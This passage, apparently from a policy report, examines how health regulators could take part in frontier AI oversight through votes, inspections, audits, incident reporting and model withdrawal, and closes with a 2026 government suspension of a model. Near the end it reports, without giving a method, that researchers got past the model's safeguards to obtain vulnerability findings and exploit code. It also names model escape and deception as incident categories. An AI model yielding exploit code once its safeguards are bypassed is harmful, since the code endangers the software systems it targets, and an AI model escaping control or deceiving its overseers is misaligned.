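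The Director of National Intelligence has no vote but supplies an analysis for every review. Similarly, a health authority without a vote that wrote the biological assessment of every frontier model might influence more decisions than a voting member who read the assessment just before the meeting.

CFIUS generally works by consensus, and its governing executive order requires it to refer a case to the President if its members cannot reach a decision. It reportedly failed to agree on Nippon Steel's bid for U.S. Steel in December 2024, which left the choice to President Biden, who prohibited the purchase. President Trump later reopened the review and reversed the order. A rule that refers disagreements to a higher authority protects a dissenting agency from being outvoted, but the final decision may have little to do with that agency's evidence.

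Presidents have prohibited only 11 deals, two of them in orders that never took final effect. In 2025 the Committee adopted measures to reduce risk for 25 of the 207 full notices it reviewed, and by the end of the year it was monitoring 234 such agreements and conditions. Lead agencies negotiate these conditions, check whether companies comply and enforce them, so much of the Committee's practical influence lies in their work.

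### Members for a single case

CFIUS also brings in other agencies for particular deals. The Agriculture Secretary becomes a member for deals that involve farmland, agricultural biotechnology or the agriculture industry. The chair decides with the secretary's coordination whether a deal qualifies. HHS has a looser connection to CFIUS, which names it in its annual report for 2025 among the agencies involved "as needed".

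The difference between permanent and case-by-case membership matters most before a case begins. CFIUS can examine a deal that nobody has notified it about if one of its members has reason to think the deal may raise security concerns. HHS would first have to persuade a member. In 2017 Senator Charles Grassley introduced a bill to make the secretaries of Agriculture and HHS permanent members (Congressional Research Service, 2017), but both departments still join case by case.

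Agriculture's experience also shows that occasional members can miss what happens between cases. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Foreign Investment in U.S. Agricultural Land*, the department does not participate fully in the Committee's work at staff or senior level. Squire Patton Boggs' *General Trend in Increased USDA and CFIUS Scrutiny* (2026) reports that the department's records of foreign-owned land reached security agencies early in the process only if staff scanned the forms and e-mailed them. Treasury and Agriculture signed an agreement in July 2025 that promised better information sharing.

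A seat does not extend the body's jurisdiction. In 2022 Treasury decided that CFIUS had no authority over a Chinese firm's purchase of land near an Air Force base in North Dakota. Making the Department of Agriculture a full member would not have changed that, just as giving a health regulator a seat would not widen the June order's cyber-only review.

### What a member needs besides the seat

**Security clearance.** The benchmark under the June 2026 order is classified, so a health official without a clearance could not read it. Even officials with clearances need a work-related reason to see particular material and a secure place to read it. An authority that waits for a crisis before seeking clearances will probably get them too late to take part in the decision.

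**Access to the model and the results.** The agreements that give governments early access can limit who uses the model and who sees the findings, so they would have to cover the health member's scientists as well as the central testers. Those scientists need the raw answers as well as the scores. The insurance expert in the Prudential case lacked comparable access. He complained that he could not see the deliberations of the international regulators who had already named the company a global risk, even though the Council had its own agreement on sharing information.

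**Staff.** Heads of agencies have little time to study test results, so the value of a seat depends on the staff who prepare its holder. Even CFIUS, which has a statute and long experience, is short of such staff. Covington's *Update on Current CFIUS Operations and Key Takeaways from 2025 Annual Report* (2026) reports that the Committee still handles easy cases on time but struggles to coordinate complicated ones, partly because seasoned career officials have left. In 2025 Treasury set up an office of scientists, engineers and data specialists to support CFIUS reviews. An AI body with a similar office would depend less on its members for technical knowledge.

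**A dedicated budget** would let a health authority staff its seat without taking people away from device reviews or outbreak work. In the 2024 financial year, FSOC had 36 full-time equivalent staff and $11 million, and the research office that supports it had 162 staff and $119 million. Large banks pay for both through a levy. FSOC's budget also covers an office for its insurance expert, who has no agency to support him. Annual funding from Congress can lapse, as it did in 2025, when CFIUS had to pause the deadlines on active cases for more than 120 days in total.

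**Legal permission to share trade secrets.** The federal Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for officials to disclose companies' secrets without legal authority, and medical device law separately restricts what FDA can reveal outside HHS. FDA's member might therefore know from a manufacturer's file how a device depends on a model but be unable to tell the NSA. The same problem would arise if model developers sent FDA confidential files, as FDA has suggested they could. The law that creates the body should allow information to be shared in both directions and extend the duty of secrecy to everyone who receives it. CFIUS works under such a duty, and the filings it receives from companies are exempt from public records law.

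### A vote without access, and access without a vote

Suppose the FDA has a vote on an AI body but no access to the model. Its representative learns from a two-page note that the model passed, but cannot tell whether the testers asked the model about chest pain at all. The representative can ask questions, vote against release and publish a dissent. But colleagues will reasonably give little weight to an objection without evidence, so the vote will often follow the staff's recommendation.

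A detailee from the FDA sits with the testers and has no vote. She sees that the health questions all come from medical exams and suggests adding messages from real patients. If the new questions reveal a serious weakness, the two-page note changes before any voting member reads it. But if her manager rejects the suggestion, she has no formal way to take it further.

An FDA employee on loan to an AI oversight body cannot speak for FDA. Federal employees on loan to FSOC report to the Council while their home agency pays them, and an AI body would probably use a similar rule. The detailees that members of the U.S. Congress proposed in S. 5616 would have brought expertise into the office without committing HHS to anything. A regulator that needs both influence over the evidence and a formal say would have to send a detailee and keep a separate representative, and the law would have to let the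 two discuss unreleased models.

### One decision under three rules

In this invented example, a national body has nine voting members and the legal power to delay a model's release. CDC holds the health seat. A new model passes the cyber tests, and its developer wants to release it in two weeks. CDC's scientists, testing a version that doesn't refuse requests, find that it corrects laboratory mistakes that earlier models missed. They don't know whether novices could act on the corrections. A laboratory trial to find out would take about eight weeks. Five of the other members want to allow the release, two share CDC's concern, and one is undecided.

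Under consultation, the chair asks for CDC's view, receives a warning and approves the release on time. CDC may still have won a smaller concession, such as tighter filters on biology questions. If the rule requires a written answer, the chair must explain why the body did not wait for the trial. CDC has no power of its own over the model, so after the approval it can only prepare for the risk or appeal to the HHS secretary.

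Under a majority rule, the five votes for release are enough. A two-thirds rule would help CDC, because release would then need six votes and the outcome would depend on the undecided member. The wording of the motion also matters. If the developer may release the model unless the body votes to stop it, CDC needs five votes for a delay and has three, or four if the undecided member joins it.

Under health concurrence, the release cannot go ahead until CDC agrees, even if the other eight members all want it. CDC can ask for the full trial, or accept a limited release to vetted users while the trial runs. Hospitals that hoped to use the model and companies that wanted it to find software flaws will also wait. The concurrence rule has to specify whether CDC can refuse because a risk is unresolved or must show that harm is likely. It also needs a deadline and a default outcome if CDC misses it.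 If silence counts as agreement, an understaffed authority could lose its veto because it did not respond in time.

### Lead agencies and panels for frontier models

An AI body could also bring in a health authority through either of the two CFIUS procedures. Under a lead-agency rule, the body's permanent staff would run every review with a co-lead chosen according to the risk. In the illustration, the biological results would make CDC the co-lead for that part of the review. CDC would receive the full file, draft the questions to the developer and negotiate conditions such as filters or limits on who can use the model. Other members would comment by a fixed date. After release, CDC would check that the developer kept to the conditions and report any breach to the body.

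A convened panel would have a small permanent membership and add members only for certain risks. It needs a written trigger for adding them, such as a biology score above a set level or a warning from an outside tester. The law must specify who judges whether the trigger applies. Following the agriculture rule, the chair would judge this in coordination with the health authority, so the authority must be told about borderline results. For a biological risk, the added members might be CDC, NIH and the Department of Energy. They would see the same material as the permanent members, report or vote only on the biological question, and leave when the case closed.

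FSOC's statute offers a simple legal basis for such a panel. The Council can appoint special technical committees that include outsiders, and must publish the members' names if any come from outside the federal government. Members of an AI panel would need clearances and confidentiality agreements before the first case, since two weeks is too short to arrange them.

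## Inspecting and auditing developers and deployed systems

Clearances and confidentiality agreements let a panel's members read a file, but someone first needs the legal right to obtain it. In an inspection, a public authority uses statutory powers to examine premises, records or systems itself. An audit may be based on a statute, a contract or a developer's own promise, and a private firm often conducts it. Health regulators can closely examine the products that hospitals use, but they can see much less of the models inside those products.

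| Who looks | At what | What they can demand | Where the power stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA | Medical devices and their makers | Entry to premises, design files, complaint records, audits of suppliers | Its quality rules don't cover makers of components |
| European Commission, through the AI Office | General-purpose models | Documents, technical access to the model, source code | Most medical devices built on the model belong to national authorities |
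| National device regulators in the EU | Medical devices, their makers and suppliers | Documents, samples, entry to premises | No power to evaluate a general-purpose model |
| Auditors under the proposed FRONTIER Act | Large frontier developers | Records, staff and systems | Catastrophic risks only |

### Tests before release

No American authority has a general right to examine a frontier model before its release, since the access in the June 2026 order is voluntary. FDA has much more power over medical devices. A company can't sell a riskier device until FDA has reviewed the evidence, and FDA can hold up the sale by asking for more if the evidence is thin. But FDA applies this pressure to the device maker, not to the developer of the underlying model. If a reviewer asks what data the model was trained on, the device maker may not know and may have no way to make the developer answer.

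Updates are even harder to oversee. In 2022 Congress confirmed that FDA can approve a "predetermined change control plan", in which a manufacturer describes future changes to a device and how it will test them. The manufacturer can then make those changes without submitting a new application. This works well when the manufacturer controls the software. If another company develops the model and changes it, the plan may not cover the change, and the manufacturer may not learn of it in time.

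A device maker can protect itself by paying for a fixed version of the model and testing each new version before switching. This protection lasts until the developer retires the old version. FDA could ask to see the maker's agreement with the developer on versions and notice periods when it reviews the device. This would cost little and require no power over the developer.

Britain is moving towards similar plans. The MHRA set up an independent National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare in September 2025, and the Commission published 44 recommendations a year later. Recommendation 6 would introduce change control plans that limit how far an adaptive device may change, according to Mondaq's *Regulating AI In Healthcare*. The MHRA has promised draft guidance on these plans by December 2026.

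The Commission also wants staged authorisation, in which hospitals would use a new product under close supervision while its maker gathers evidence for a fuller authorisation. The MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) compares this to the "L-plates" on a learner driver's car. The announcement refers to "new AI models", but the agency's powers concern medical devices, so the stages would presumably apply to a clinical product and not to the general model behind it.

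The MHRA has some experience with this kind of supervised trial. In its AI Airlock "sandbox", companies and regulators work through problems with AI devices. The second phase ran from April 2025 to May 2026 and produced seven case studies, according to the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report*.

At this stage, a health member mainly contributes knowledge of how systems are used in practice. *Reflections on the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), from ai@cam, the University of Cambridge's AI programme, argues that asking whether a model is safe is necessary but not enough. A hospital also has to ask whether its staff are using the system safely for a particular purpose. Clinicians know how staff use software on busy wards, and device reviewers know from past cases which mistakes went unnoticed in testing.

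### How far the comparison with FDA goes

In *Safe before sale* (2023), the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, drew on the FDA's oversight of complex medical devices. It recommended a similar approach to foundation models, with approval gates, a requirement that developers show their models are safe, and monitoring after release. It also recommended that regulators examine important safety evidence themselves, with help from outside auditors, and charge the industry fees to fund this work.

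Daniel Carpenter, a leading scholar of the FDA, and Carson Ezell replied to such proposals in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They doubted that FDA-style approval would suit frontier models if governments simply copied it, because the product is hard to define, many companies share in making and using it, and nobody can assign reliable probabilities to some of the harms. They thought that better tests and experience with other kinds of AI regulation could overcome some of these problems, so they did not rule out approval in the future.

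The AI Now Institute, an American research group, published *Lessons from the FDA for AI* the same year. It put more weight on the knowledge that FDA's premarket approval produces. Drug companies run expensive trials because they can't sell the drug otherwise, and a regulator that steps in only after launch has much less leverage.

These arguments are all partly right, but about different harms. Requiring approval before release is most useful for a danger that one release could make irreversible, such as useful help with a pathogen, and testers can at least name that danger in advance. The objection about undefined products is much stronger for patient care. There, the better part of the FDA model comes after approval, when the agency inspects manufacturers and collects reports of injuries. A government could copy that part without requiring a licence for every model.

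A frontier AI oversight body would have to be careful in copying FDA's system for reporting injuries from medical devices. That system depends on doctors and companies noticing that a device contributed to an injury, and it misses many cases where they don't. Chatbot harms would be harder to notice, because a wrong sentence leaves less evidence than a broken hip implant.

### Inspectors at the device maker

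FDA inspectors may enter a device maker's premises at reasonable times and examine equipment, products and the records that device law requires, but not financial or pricing data. Since 2022 the agency has also been able to request records from device makers before an inspection or instead of one. This suits software, because a software firm's office usually has little to inspect in person.

A new quality regulation took effect in February 2026 and widened what FDA inspectors can read. The old rule had kept them from reading a maker's internal audits and its audits of suppliers. An inspector can now ask how the maker of a triage assistant checked the company that supplies its model. If the maker only read the developer's system card and signed the standard contract, FDA can object to the maker's controls.

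The inspector still can't ordinarily follow the problem to the developer. FDA's quality rules apply to makers of finished devices and only encourage component makers to follow them. The statute's definition of a device includes components, so the agency might argue that its authority extends further, but its August 2026 discussion paper left that question open. The device maker could demand an audit right in its contract with the developer. A large hospital group or device company might get one, but a start-up that buys the same access as thousands of other customers almost certainly won't.

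The EU's medical device regulation lets regulators inspect device makers and their suppliers and subcontractors, unannounced if necessary. Ireland's device regulator, the HPRA, could therefore argue that a model developer is a supplier to the maker of a triage assistant. But most frontier developers train their models in the United States, outside an Irish inspector's reach. Even a willing developer with a Dublin office may have nobody there who can explain why a model's answers changed. Inspectors would also need the skills to test the model.

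### The European Commission's powers over models

The Commission has those skills, or can hire people who do. Under the AI Act as adopted in 2024, it can require a developer to hand over the documents the Act makes developers keep and any other information needed to judge compliance. If this isn't enough, or to investigate a systemic risk, the AI Office can evaluate the model after consulting the AI Board. It can appoint independent experts and request access to the source code, or to the model through the developer's interface or other technical means. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

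The Act's definition of systemic risk includes harm to public health that can spread at scale through the products built on a model. A model update that made clinical AI assistants across Europe miss heart attacks could arguably qualify. Health authorities would have to make that argument through their country's representative when the AI Office consults the Board. A panel of independent scientists, which could include people with medical training, can also send the Office a formal alert about a model.

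National authorities have their own rights over systems the Act calls "high-risk", which carry strict duties because of what they are used for. They can demand full documentation from the provider (the company that put the system on the market) and access to the data it used to train and test the system. They can demand source code only if they give reasons and have already tried other ways of checking. A provider that built a triage assistant on someone else's model can hand over its own fine-tuning data but has nothing to hand over about the model's original training. For medical devices, the duties behind these rights start only in August 2028, so until then a device regulator has to rely mostly on device law.

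The same legal system therefore gives the power to evaluate a model and the power to inspect a hospital product to different offices. The 30-day information request is the formal link between the offices. An official on loan from a device regulator to the AI Office would be a faster link.

### Compliance audits and verification under the FRONTIER Act

American law has no counterpart to the Commission's evaluation power. The closest proposal is Representative Jay Obernolte's *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a bill from July 2026 that lapses in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. It would have private organisations do most of the checking, overseen by an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security.

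How much checking a company faces would depend on its revenue and AI development spending over the previous three years. A "large" frontier developer has more than $50 million in revenue and has spent at least $1 billion on developing AI. A "very large" one has more than $5 billion in revenue and has spent at least $10 billion.

Every large developer would have to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. Once a year it would hire an independent auditor to check whether it had done so. The auditor could see the records, staff and systems it reasonably needed, though the developer could forbid note-taking or insist that the auditor read documents on its premises. Neither company could have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay couldn't depend on the result. The developer would publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days.

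The bill is unclear about what the government would see. One provision gives the Under Secretary a redacted audit report, while another requires the developer to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy of anything it redacts before publication. Congress should resolve this, because the parts a developer redacts are probably the ones a regulator would most want to read.

Very large developers would also have to retain an "independent verification organisation" licensed by the Under Secretary. If a developer's framework promised to test each model for biological dangers with a multiple-choice exam, the annual auditor would check that the developer gave the exam, while the verification organisation could object that the exam is a poor test.

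The sequence after each verification report is tight:

1. At least every six months, the organisation sends its findings to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time.
2. Within 14 days of receiving them, the developer tells the organisation how it will fix any problems.
3. Within another seven days, the organisation gives a signed opinion on whether those fixes are adequate.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the original report, the developer sends the Under Secretary a summary that includes this opinion.

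New information can require an extra report within seven days, and the Under Secretary can order an assessment at any time, for instance after an incident. If the organisation finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours for a possible emergency order.

The developer chooses its verification organisation, which gives it an incentive to choose a lenient one. To counter this, the bill requires licence applicants to show that they are independent of the AI industry. The Under Secretary must also revoke an organisation's licence if models it verified turn out to fall short, unless the organisation had found the problem and the developer ignored its advice. But people hurt in a catastrophe could sue the organisation only for willful misconduct, which they would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence, so the main risk to a careless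 organisation would be losing its licence.

### Sectoral regulators in the bill

None of the bill's provisions on rulemaking, audits, verification or incident reports gives a role to FDA, CDC or any other sectoral regulator. These regulators might be able to serve on the bill's expert panels, because it doesn't specify who sits on them. The Under Secretary must write procedures for panels on one or more specific catastrophic risks, which would advise on granting and revoking verification licences.

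A panel on biological weapons would suit CDC and NIH, and it might have more influence than its narrow job suggests, because its members could advise against licensing an applicant whose biological tests they considered too weak. A refusal would affect every developer the applicant hoped to verify. But the members would be judging methods, and the bill gives them no right to see a particular model's results.

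A verification organisation may also subcontract part of its work to specialists, such as a biosecurity laboratory or possibly a team from a teaching hospital, while remaining responsible for the result.

Ordinary patient harm is outside the scheme. A "catastrophic risk" must involve death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The model must also have helped with a weapon, done something without meaningful human oversight that would be a serious crime if a person did it, or escaped control. Bad advice about chest pain could kill hundreds of people in separate incidents at different hospitals without meeting that definition.

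The bill's standard for adequate safety still involves medicine indirectly, because it depends on whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. Some of those benefits will be medical, and a developer's own estimate of its model's benefits is likely to be generous. FDA has long experience weighing benefits against risks, so Commerce would do well to ask for its help when writing the rules for assessments.

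Illinois has its own audit law, SB 315. A state can require audits of companies that do business there, but it can't assign work to FDA or CDC, so any health authority involved in a state scheme would have to be a state authority. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act, the Illinois attorney general could opt in to receive the federal audit and verification reports and could sue developers for violations. Unless the federal law displaced the state one, a developer covered by both would want a single audit to satisfy both. One audit could do so if both laws cover the same promises over the same period, and the auditor would need to plan for it from the start.

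### Monitoring after deployment in Britain

Hospitals use AI devices every day but tests and audits happen only at intervals, so the National Commission wants the devices monitored continuously throughout their working lives. According to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*, the Commission recommends more regular performance reports and a way for makers to report that a device is getting worse before it injures somebody. It also calls for fines on makers that break the rules. The Commission heard from more than 12,000 people over the year. In an earlier survey, 65 percent of respondents thought monitoring of products already on the market had to improve.

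The MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations* (2026) accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October, but acceptance does not by itself change the law. The government has committed to legislative reform, as Gowling WLG's *AI In Healthcare* (2026) notes, and plans to publish a roadmap with dates and responsibilities by spring 2027.

The response to general-purpose models is cautious. Burges Salmon's *UK Regulation Of AI In Healthcare Will Move To Lifecycle Monitoring* (2026) describes a commitment to explore an opt-in "master file", much like the confidential file that the FDA has suggested. The MHRA also plans guidance on how a device maker should document which model it uses, the model's origin and its risks. The guidance may be more useful than the file, because a developer can decline to create a file, but the MHRA could expect every device maker to know the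 name and version of the model it uses.

The Commission also wants device makers, hospitals, health professionals and regulators to share responsibility for safe use. It proposes that contracts between makers and hospitals specify who will run which safety checks, so that frontline staff are not "left carrying the full weight of post-deployment responsibilities". This is sensible, but such contracts don't bind the model developer, so the maker would need a matching promise from the developer, such as notice before each update.

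The government will set up a working group on these responsibilities that includes the health department, the MHRA, the Care Quality Commission, the professional regulators and NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the health service. A separate programme board will meet quarterly to oversee delivery. Burges Salmon's account of the two bodies lists a wide range of health organisations but not AISI, which tests AI models for the government. "Other bodies" may join the working group, and AISI should be one of them, because no one else in the British government can examine a frontier model in as much depth.

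Some of the most common hospital tools remain outside medical device law. The MHRA (2026) confirmed in July that an "AI scribe" is not a medical device if it only transcribes or summarises consultations, drafts letters or suggests codes for a clinician to check. A scribe is a medical device if it supports diagnosis or places orders without a clinician's review. The government plans to consult by spring 2027 on how to draw this line, and may consider what a product does as well as what its maker says it is for. It may also exempt some products, so the MHRA's remit could expand for some kinds of product and shrink for others.

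In the meantime, the Health Services Safety Investigations Body, which investigates patient safety in England, can look at scribes. It recently opened an investigation into their use in hospitals, according to *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations* (Taylor, 2026). It can study a whole ward, including the staff and the software together, without first deciding whether the software is a device.

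### One death and who hears about it

Return to the hypothetical triage assistant that FDA has cleared as a device. A man describes pressure in his chest, the assistant tells him to wait until morning, and he dies. The developer had updated the model nine days earlier. In the United States, the report would travel roughly like this:

| Link | Duty and deadline | Where it can break |
|---|---|---|
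| Family or doctor to hospital safety team | None on the family | Nobody connects the death with the assistant |
| Hospital to FDA and the device maker | Ten working days for a death | No duty if the product isn't a device |
| Device maker to FDA | 30 days, or five working days if urgent action is needed | The maker doesn't know that the model changed |
| Device maker to model developer | Whatever their contract requires | Patient privacy and missing records |
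| FDA to Commerce's testing centre | None | Trade secrets law and no regular channel |
| Developer to its other customers | No general duty | Commercial secrecy and fear of lawsuits |

The first break is the most likely. If the man dies at home, the hospital may learn of it days later, and his doctor may never see the conversation. Suppose his daughter finds the conversation on his phone and complains. The hospital's safety officer then has reason to suspect the device and reports the death to the FDA and the maker.

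American privacy law lets the hospital give patient details to both of them for this purpose. The model developer is in a different position because FDA probably doesn't regulate it, so the maker may remove details before sending it the conversation. If the maker removes too much, the developer's engineers can't reproduce the mistake.

FDA now knows that one assistant gave one dangerous answer. It publishes a version of many device reports in a searchable database, so Commerce's testers could read about the death without anyone's permission. But they would have to know where to look, and the report might name only the assistant, not the model. Trade secrets law could also stop FDA from sharing what the maker told it about the model.

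The FRONTIER Act wouldn't fix this. The bill would require developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours, but that term covers stolen model weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control and certain kinds of deception, not a missed heart attack. The hospital could report through the bill's public channel, but the Under Secretary must review reports only from developers and can choose whether to review the rest. The Under Secretary must also restrict access to people with a specific need to know. The bill doesn't settle whether FDA's reviewers have that need, though Commerce could decide that they do.

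Meanwhile, an insurer's claims assistant and an airline's staff chatbot may run on the same updated model. If the update made the model too reassuring about uncertain symptoms, the model may also be too reassuring about a customer's injury claim or a mechanic's report of a strange noise. The insurance and aviation regulators would each learn of the problem from incidents in their own sector, probably weeks apart, and each might treat it as a fault in a single product. The FRONTIER Act's annual report to Congress and the President would be too late and too general to help them, since it would cover critical incidents only in anonymous, aggregated form.

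In the EU, information about the same death should be shared somewhat more widely. The device maker must report the death to the national device regulator within ten days of suspecting the link, and the developer of a model with systemic risk must report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. The Act also lets authorities exchange confidential information while protecting it, so secrecy is less of an obstacle. But the developer can report only what the device maker tells it, and the device regulator has no clear duty to send an ordinary device report to the AI Office.

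In Britain, a nurse could report a problem with a medicine or device to the MHRA through its Yellow Card scheme. Mondaq's *AI In Healthcare*, citing the Commission's call for evidence, reported that many clinicians don't know the scheme already covers AI devices. If the MHRA received the nurse's report, it could ask AISI about the model, but AISI's agreements with the developer might prevent a full answer. Recommendation 18 calls for clearer and, where appropriate, standard ways to share information across a product's life. Respondents also supported a national reporting system for AI incidents, according to techUK, a trade association for technology companies.

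A short common report would fix several of these links without changing anyone's powers. It could contain the model's name and version, the date of the last update, the product's output to the user, the harm that followed and the authority that holds the full file. It would leave out the patient's identity and the maker's design secrets. The health regulator would send it to the model overseer within a few days of receiving a serious case. The overseer would then ask other regulators about similar cases and ask the developer what had changed.

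The overseer would receive many reports that had nothing to do with the model, since some assistants fail because a hospital set them up badly. So the rule should depend only on whether the product contains a general-purpose model, which a safety officer can determine, and people with access to the model should determine the cause.

### Duplicate audits and shared evidence

More checks from more authorities also mean more repetition. techUK, which represents British technology companies, told the MHRA that suppliers with a compliant device still face several further rounds of checks by different parts of the health service. It wants a "once-assessed" system in which hospitals reuse an earlier assessment, as the government intends with its Innovator Passport. Suppliers have an interest in fewer checks, but the complaint is plausible. Having twenty hospitals read the same security documents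 doesn't make patients proportionally safer, and the staff who read them could be monitoring how the product performs on the wards.

A frontier developer could soon face several overlapping inspections. One auditor might visit for Illinois, another under the FRONTIER Act if Congress passes it, and the AI Office for the EU. Banks and device makers might also send questionnaires about the same model. Each visit would take time from the engineers who know the model best, some of whom also work on making it safer.

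Medical device regulators have set a good precedent for sharing audits. Under the Medical Device Single Audit Program, one audit of a manufacturer's quality system can serve authorities in the United States, Canada, Brazil, Australia and Japan. Each authority keeps its own powers. The FDA, for example, accepts the audit reports in place of its own routine inspections but can still send inspectors when it has a particular reason.

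Something similar could work for frontier models if authorities shared facts more readily than conclusions. One competent auditor can establish for all of them which version it examined, whether that version had its trained refusals switched off, and how the testers counted a refusal. Each regulator still has to judge whether the model is good enough for uses in its own field, such as in a bank or an emergency department. If FDA relied on a FRONTIER Act audit, it would learn whether the developer had kept its promises about catastrophic risks, but not how well the model handles questions about chest pain.

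Shared evidence can also become outdated or spread a mistake. If five regulators rely on one auditor's report, all five will miss any flaw the auditor overlooked. Each shared report should specify the exact model version it covers and expire when the developer changes the model substantially. The regulators should also repeat a few of the tests themselves, chosen without warning the auditor, which would cost far less than five full audits. These tests could sensibly include clinical questions, which a health regulator could write whether or not it had a seat on the oversight body.

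## Withdrawing a deployed system

When an inspection or a patient's death exposes a dangerous fault, somebody has to decide whether to stop one use of a system, recall one product, or suspend a model that many products use. American law has detailed rules for recalling a medical device but no dedicated procedure for suspending a model.

| Action | Legal test | Who decides | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
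| Stop one use, such as dose advice for children | In the US, the hospital's own judgement; under the AI Act, reason to think a high-risk system presents a risk | The hospital | Minutes |
| Recall one device in the US | Reasonable probability of serious harm to health or death | FDA, if the maker doesn't act first | Sales stop at once; the maker can have a hearing within ten days, before a compulsory recall |
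| Recall one device in the EU | Unacceptable risk to health or safety | National device regulator | By a deadline the regulator sets |
| Suspend a model in the EU | Action is "necessary and appropriate" | European Commission | No fixed deadline |
| Suspend a model in the US | No general power; the FRONTIER Act would require an imminent catastrophic risk | Commerce Secretary, under the bill | As soon as the developer receives the order |

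### One use or one product

A hospital's medical director can turn off a feature without having to prove anything, which makes this the quickest and least disruptive action. But one hospital sees only its own patients, and hundreds of others may keep using the same feature. FDA regulates products and normally leaves decisions about how doctors use them to the states and the professions.

The EU's AI Act goes further by requiring a hospital to suspend use of a high-risk system, and to inform the supplier and the regulator, if it has reason to think the system presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions. For AI in medical devices, this duty starts in August 2028.

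In American device law, a "recall" can mean correcting a product as well as removing it. For software that usually means an update or a return to an earlier version. Makers start nearly all recalls themselves, and they must report to FDA within ten working days if the purpose is to reduce a risk to health. If a maker refuses to act, FDA can compel it in four steps:

1. FDA finds a reasonable probability that the device would cause serious harm to health or death.
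2. It orders the maker to stop distributing the device immediately and to tell hospitals and health professionals to stop using it.
3. It offers the maker a hearing within ten days.
4. It can then turn the order into a recall.

The same statute bars the FDA from recalling a device from hospitals if the agency determines that removing it would pose a greater health risk than leaving it in use. This rule makes officials compare the two risks, and it would be just as useful for an AI model that hospitals depend on.

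In the EU, a national device regulator that finds an unacceptable risk tells the maker to correct it by a deadline. If the maker doesn't, the regulator can restrict, withdraw or recall the device. In EU law, a "withdrawal" only stops further supply, while a "recall" also covers products already in use. The regulator then notifies the other member states, and if nobody objects within two months, all member states must take corresponding action. The AI Act has its own recall procedure, but it doesn't apply where product law already offers equivalent protection. Ireland's HPRA would therefore probably recall a faulty triage assistant under device law.

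### Suspending a model in the EU

Under the AI Act as adopted in 2024, the Commission can "request" that the developer of a general-purpose model comply with its duties, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a developer that refuses, even though the word "request" sounds optional.

The legal test for recalling a model is loose. The Commission can demand that a developer reduce a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern. The text doesn't attach that condition to a recall, which need only be necessary and appropriate. Read literally, this could mean that the Commission can recall a model without evaluating it first, though a court would probably expect strong evidence for the more drastic measure.

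The AI Office can begin with a structured dialogue, and the Commission can make the developer's promises binding instead of ordering a recall. The developer normally gets at least ten working days to respond, though the Commission can act before the response in urgent cases.

General EU law also requires the Commission to act proportionately, so it ought to consider the effect on hospitals. But the Act doesn't oblige it to ask a health authority what that effect would be, and the Commission has no list of the hospital products built on each model.

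### Eighteen days without Fable 5

In June 2026 the US government explicitly limited the release of a frontier model for the first time, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the company's account. On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of one underlying model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to trusted partners working on cyber defence. Amazon researchers then found a way past Fable's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them.

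Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly raised the problem with the White House that Thursday. NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act*, citing Politico, reports that senior officials spent about 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to take the model down. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source at Anthropic who said the government called at 1 p.m. on Friday and gave the company 90 minutes, with no details of the threat. The formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

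The order applied only to foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, and barred them from both models wherever they were. But Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone.

Commerce used export law, sending an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice that one company now needs an export licence. Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* analyses it. Commerce has often sent such letters to semiconductor firms about customers in China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) considered the breadth of this one unprecedented.

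Commerce cited two provisions:

- A regulation on military-intelligence uses in a set of countries that includes Russia, China and Venezuela, although the order covered foreigners of every nationality.
- A section of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

According to the Harvard Law Review essay, it isn't clear that either provision was enough, because letting someone use a model may not count as exporting it. A user receives the model's answers but never sees its weights or source code. Commerce has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The department could reply that foreign laboratories can train their own models on Fable's answers, a process called distillation. But the rules on sharing technology with foreigners inside the United States exempt object code, the machine-readable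 form of a program, even though engineers can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it. The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June.

The public record doesn't establish whether anyone consulted the sectoral regulators. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) reports that Commerce led the technical discussions, and the other participants it names came from the National Cyber Director's office, the White House science office, Treasury and the NSA. None of them represents a health authority, and Treasury's presence doesn't show that anyone spoke for banks. Axios also reports that the government involved far more agencies, so officials may have consulted a health authority without announcing it. However, the decision took about a day, which left little time for consultation.

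Anthropic's customers lost both models but kept its others. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos-Class Fable Shutdown Raises Questions About Sovereignty and AI Continuity*, treated the shutdown as a warning to businesses that need to plan for the loss of a model. The models then returned in stages:

- On 26 June the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) put the number at around 100.
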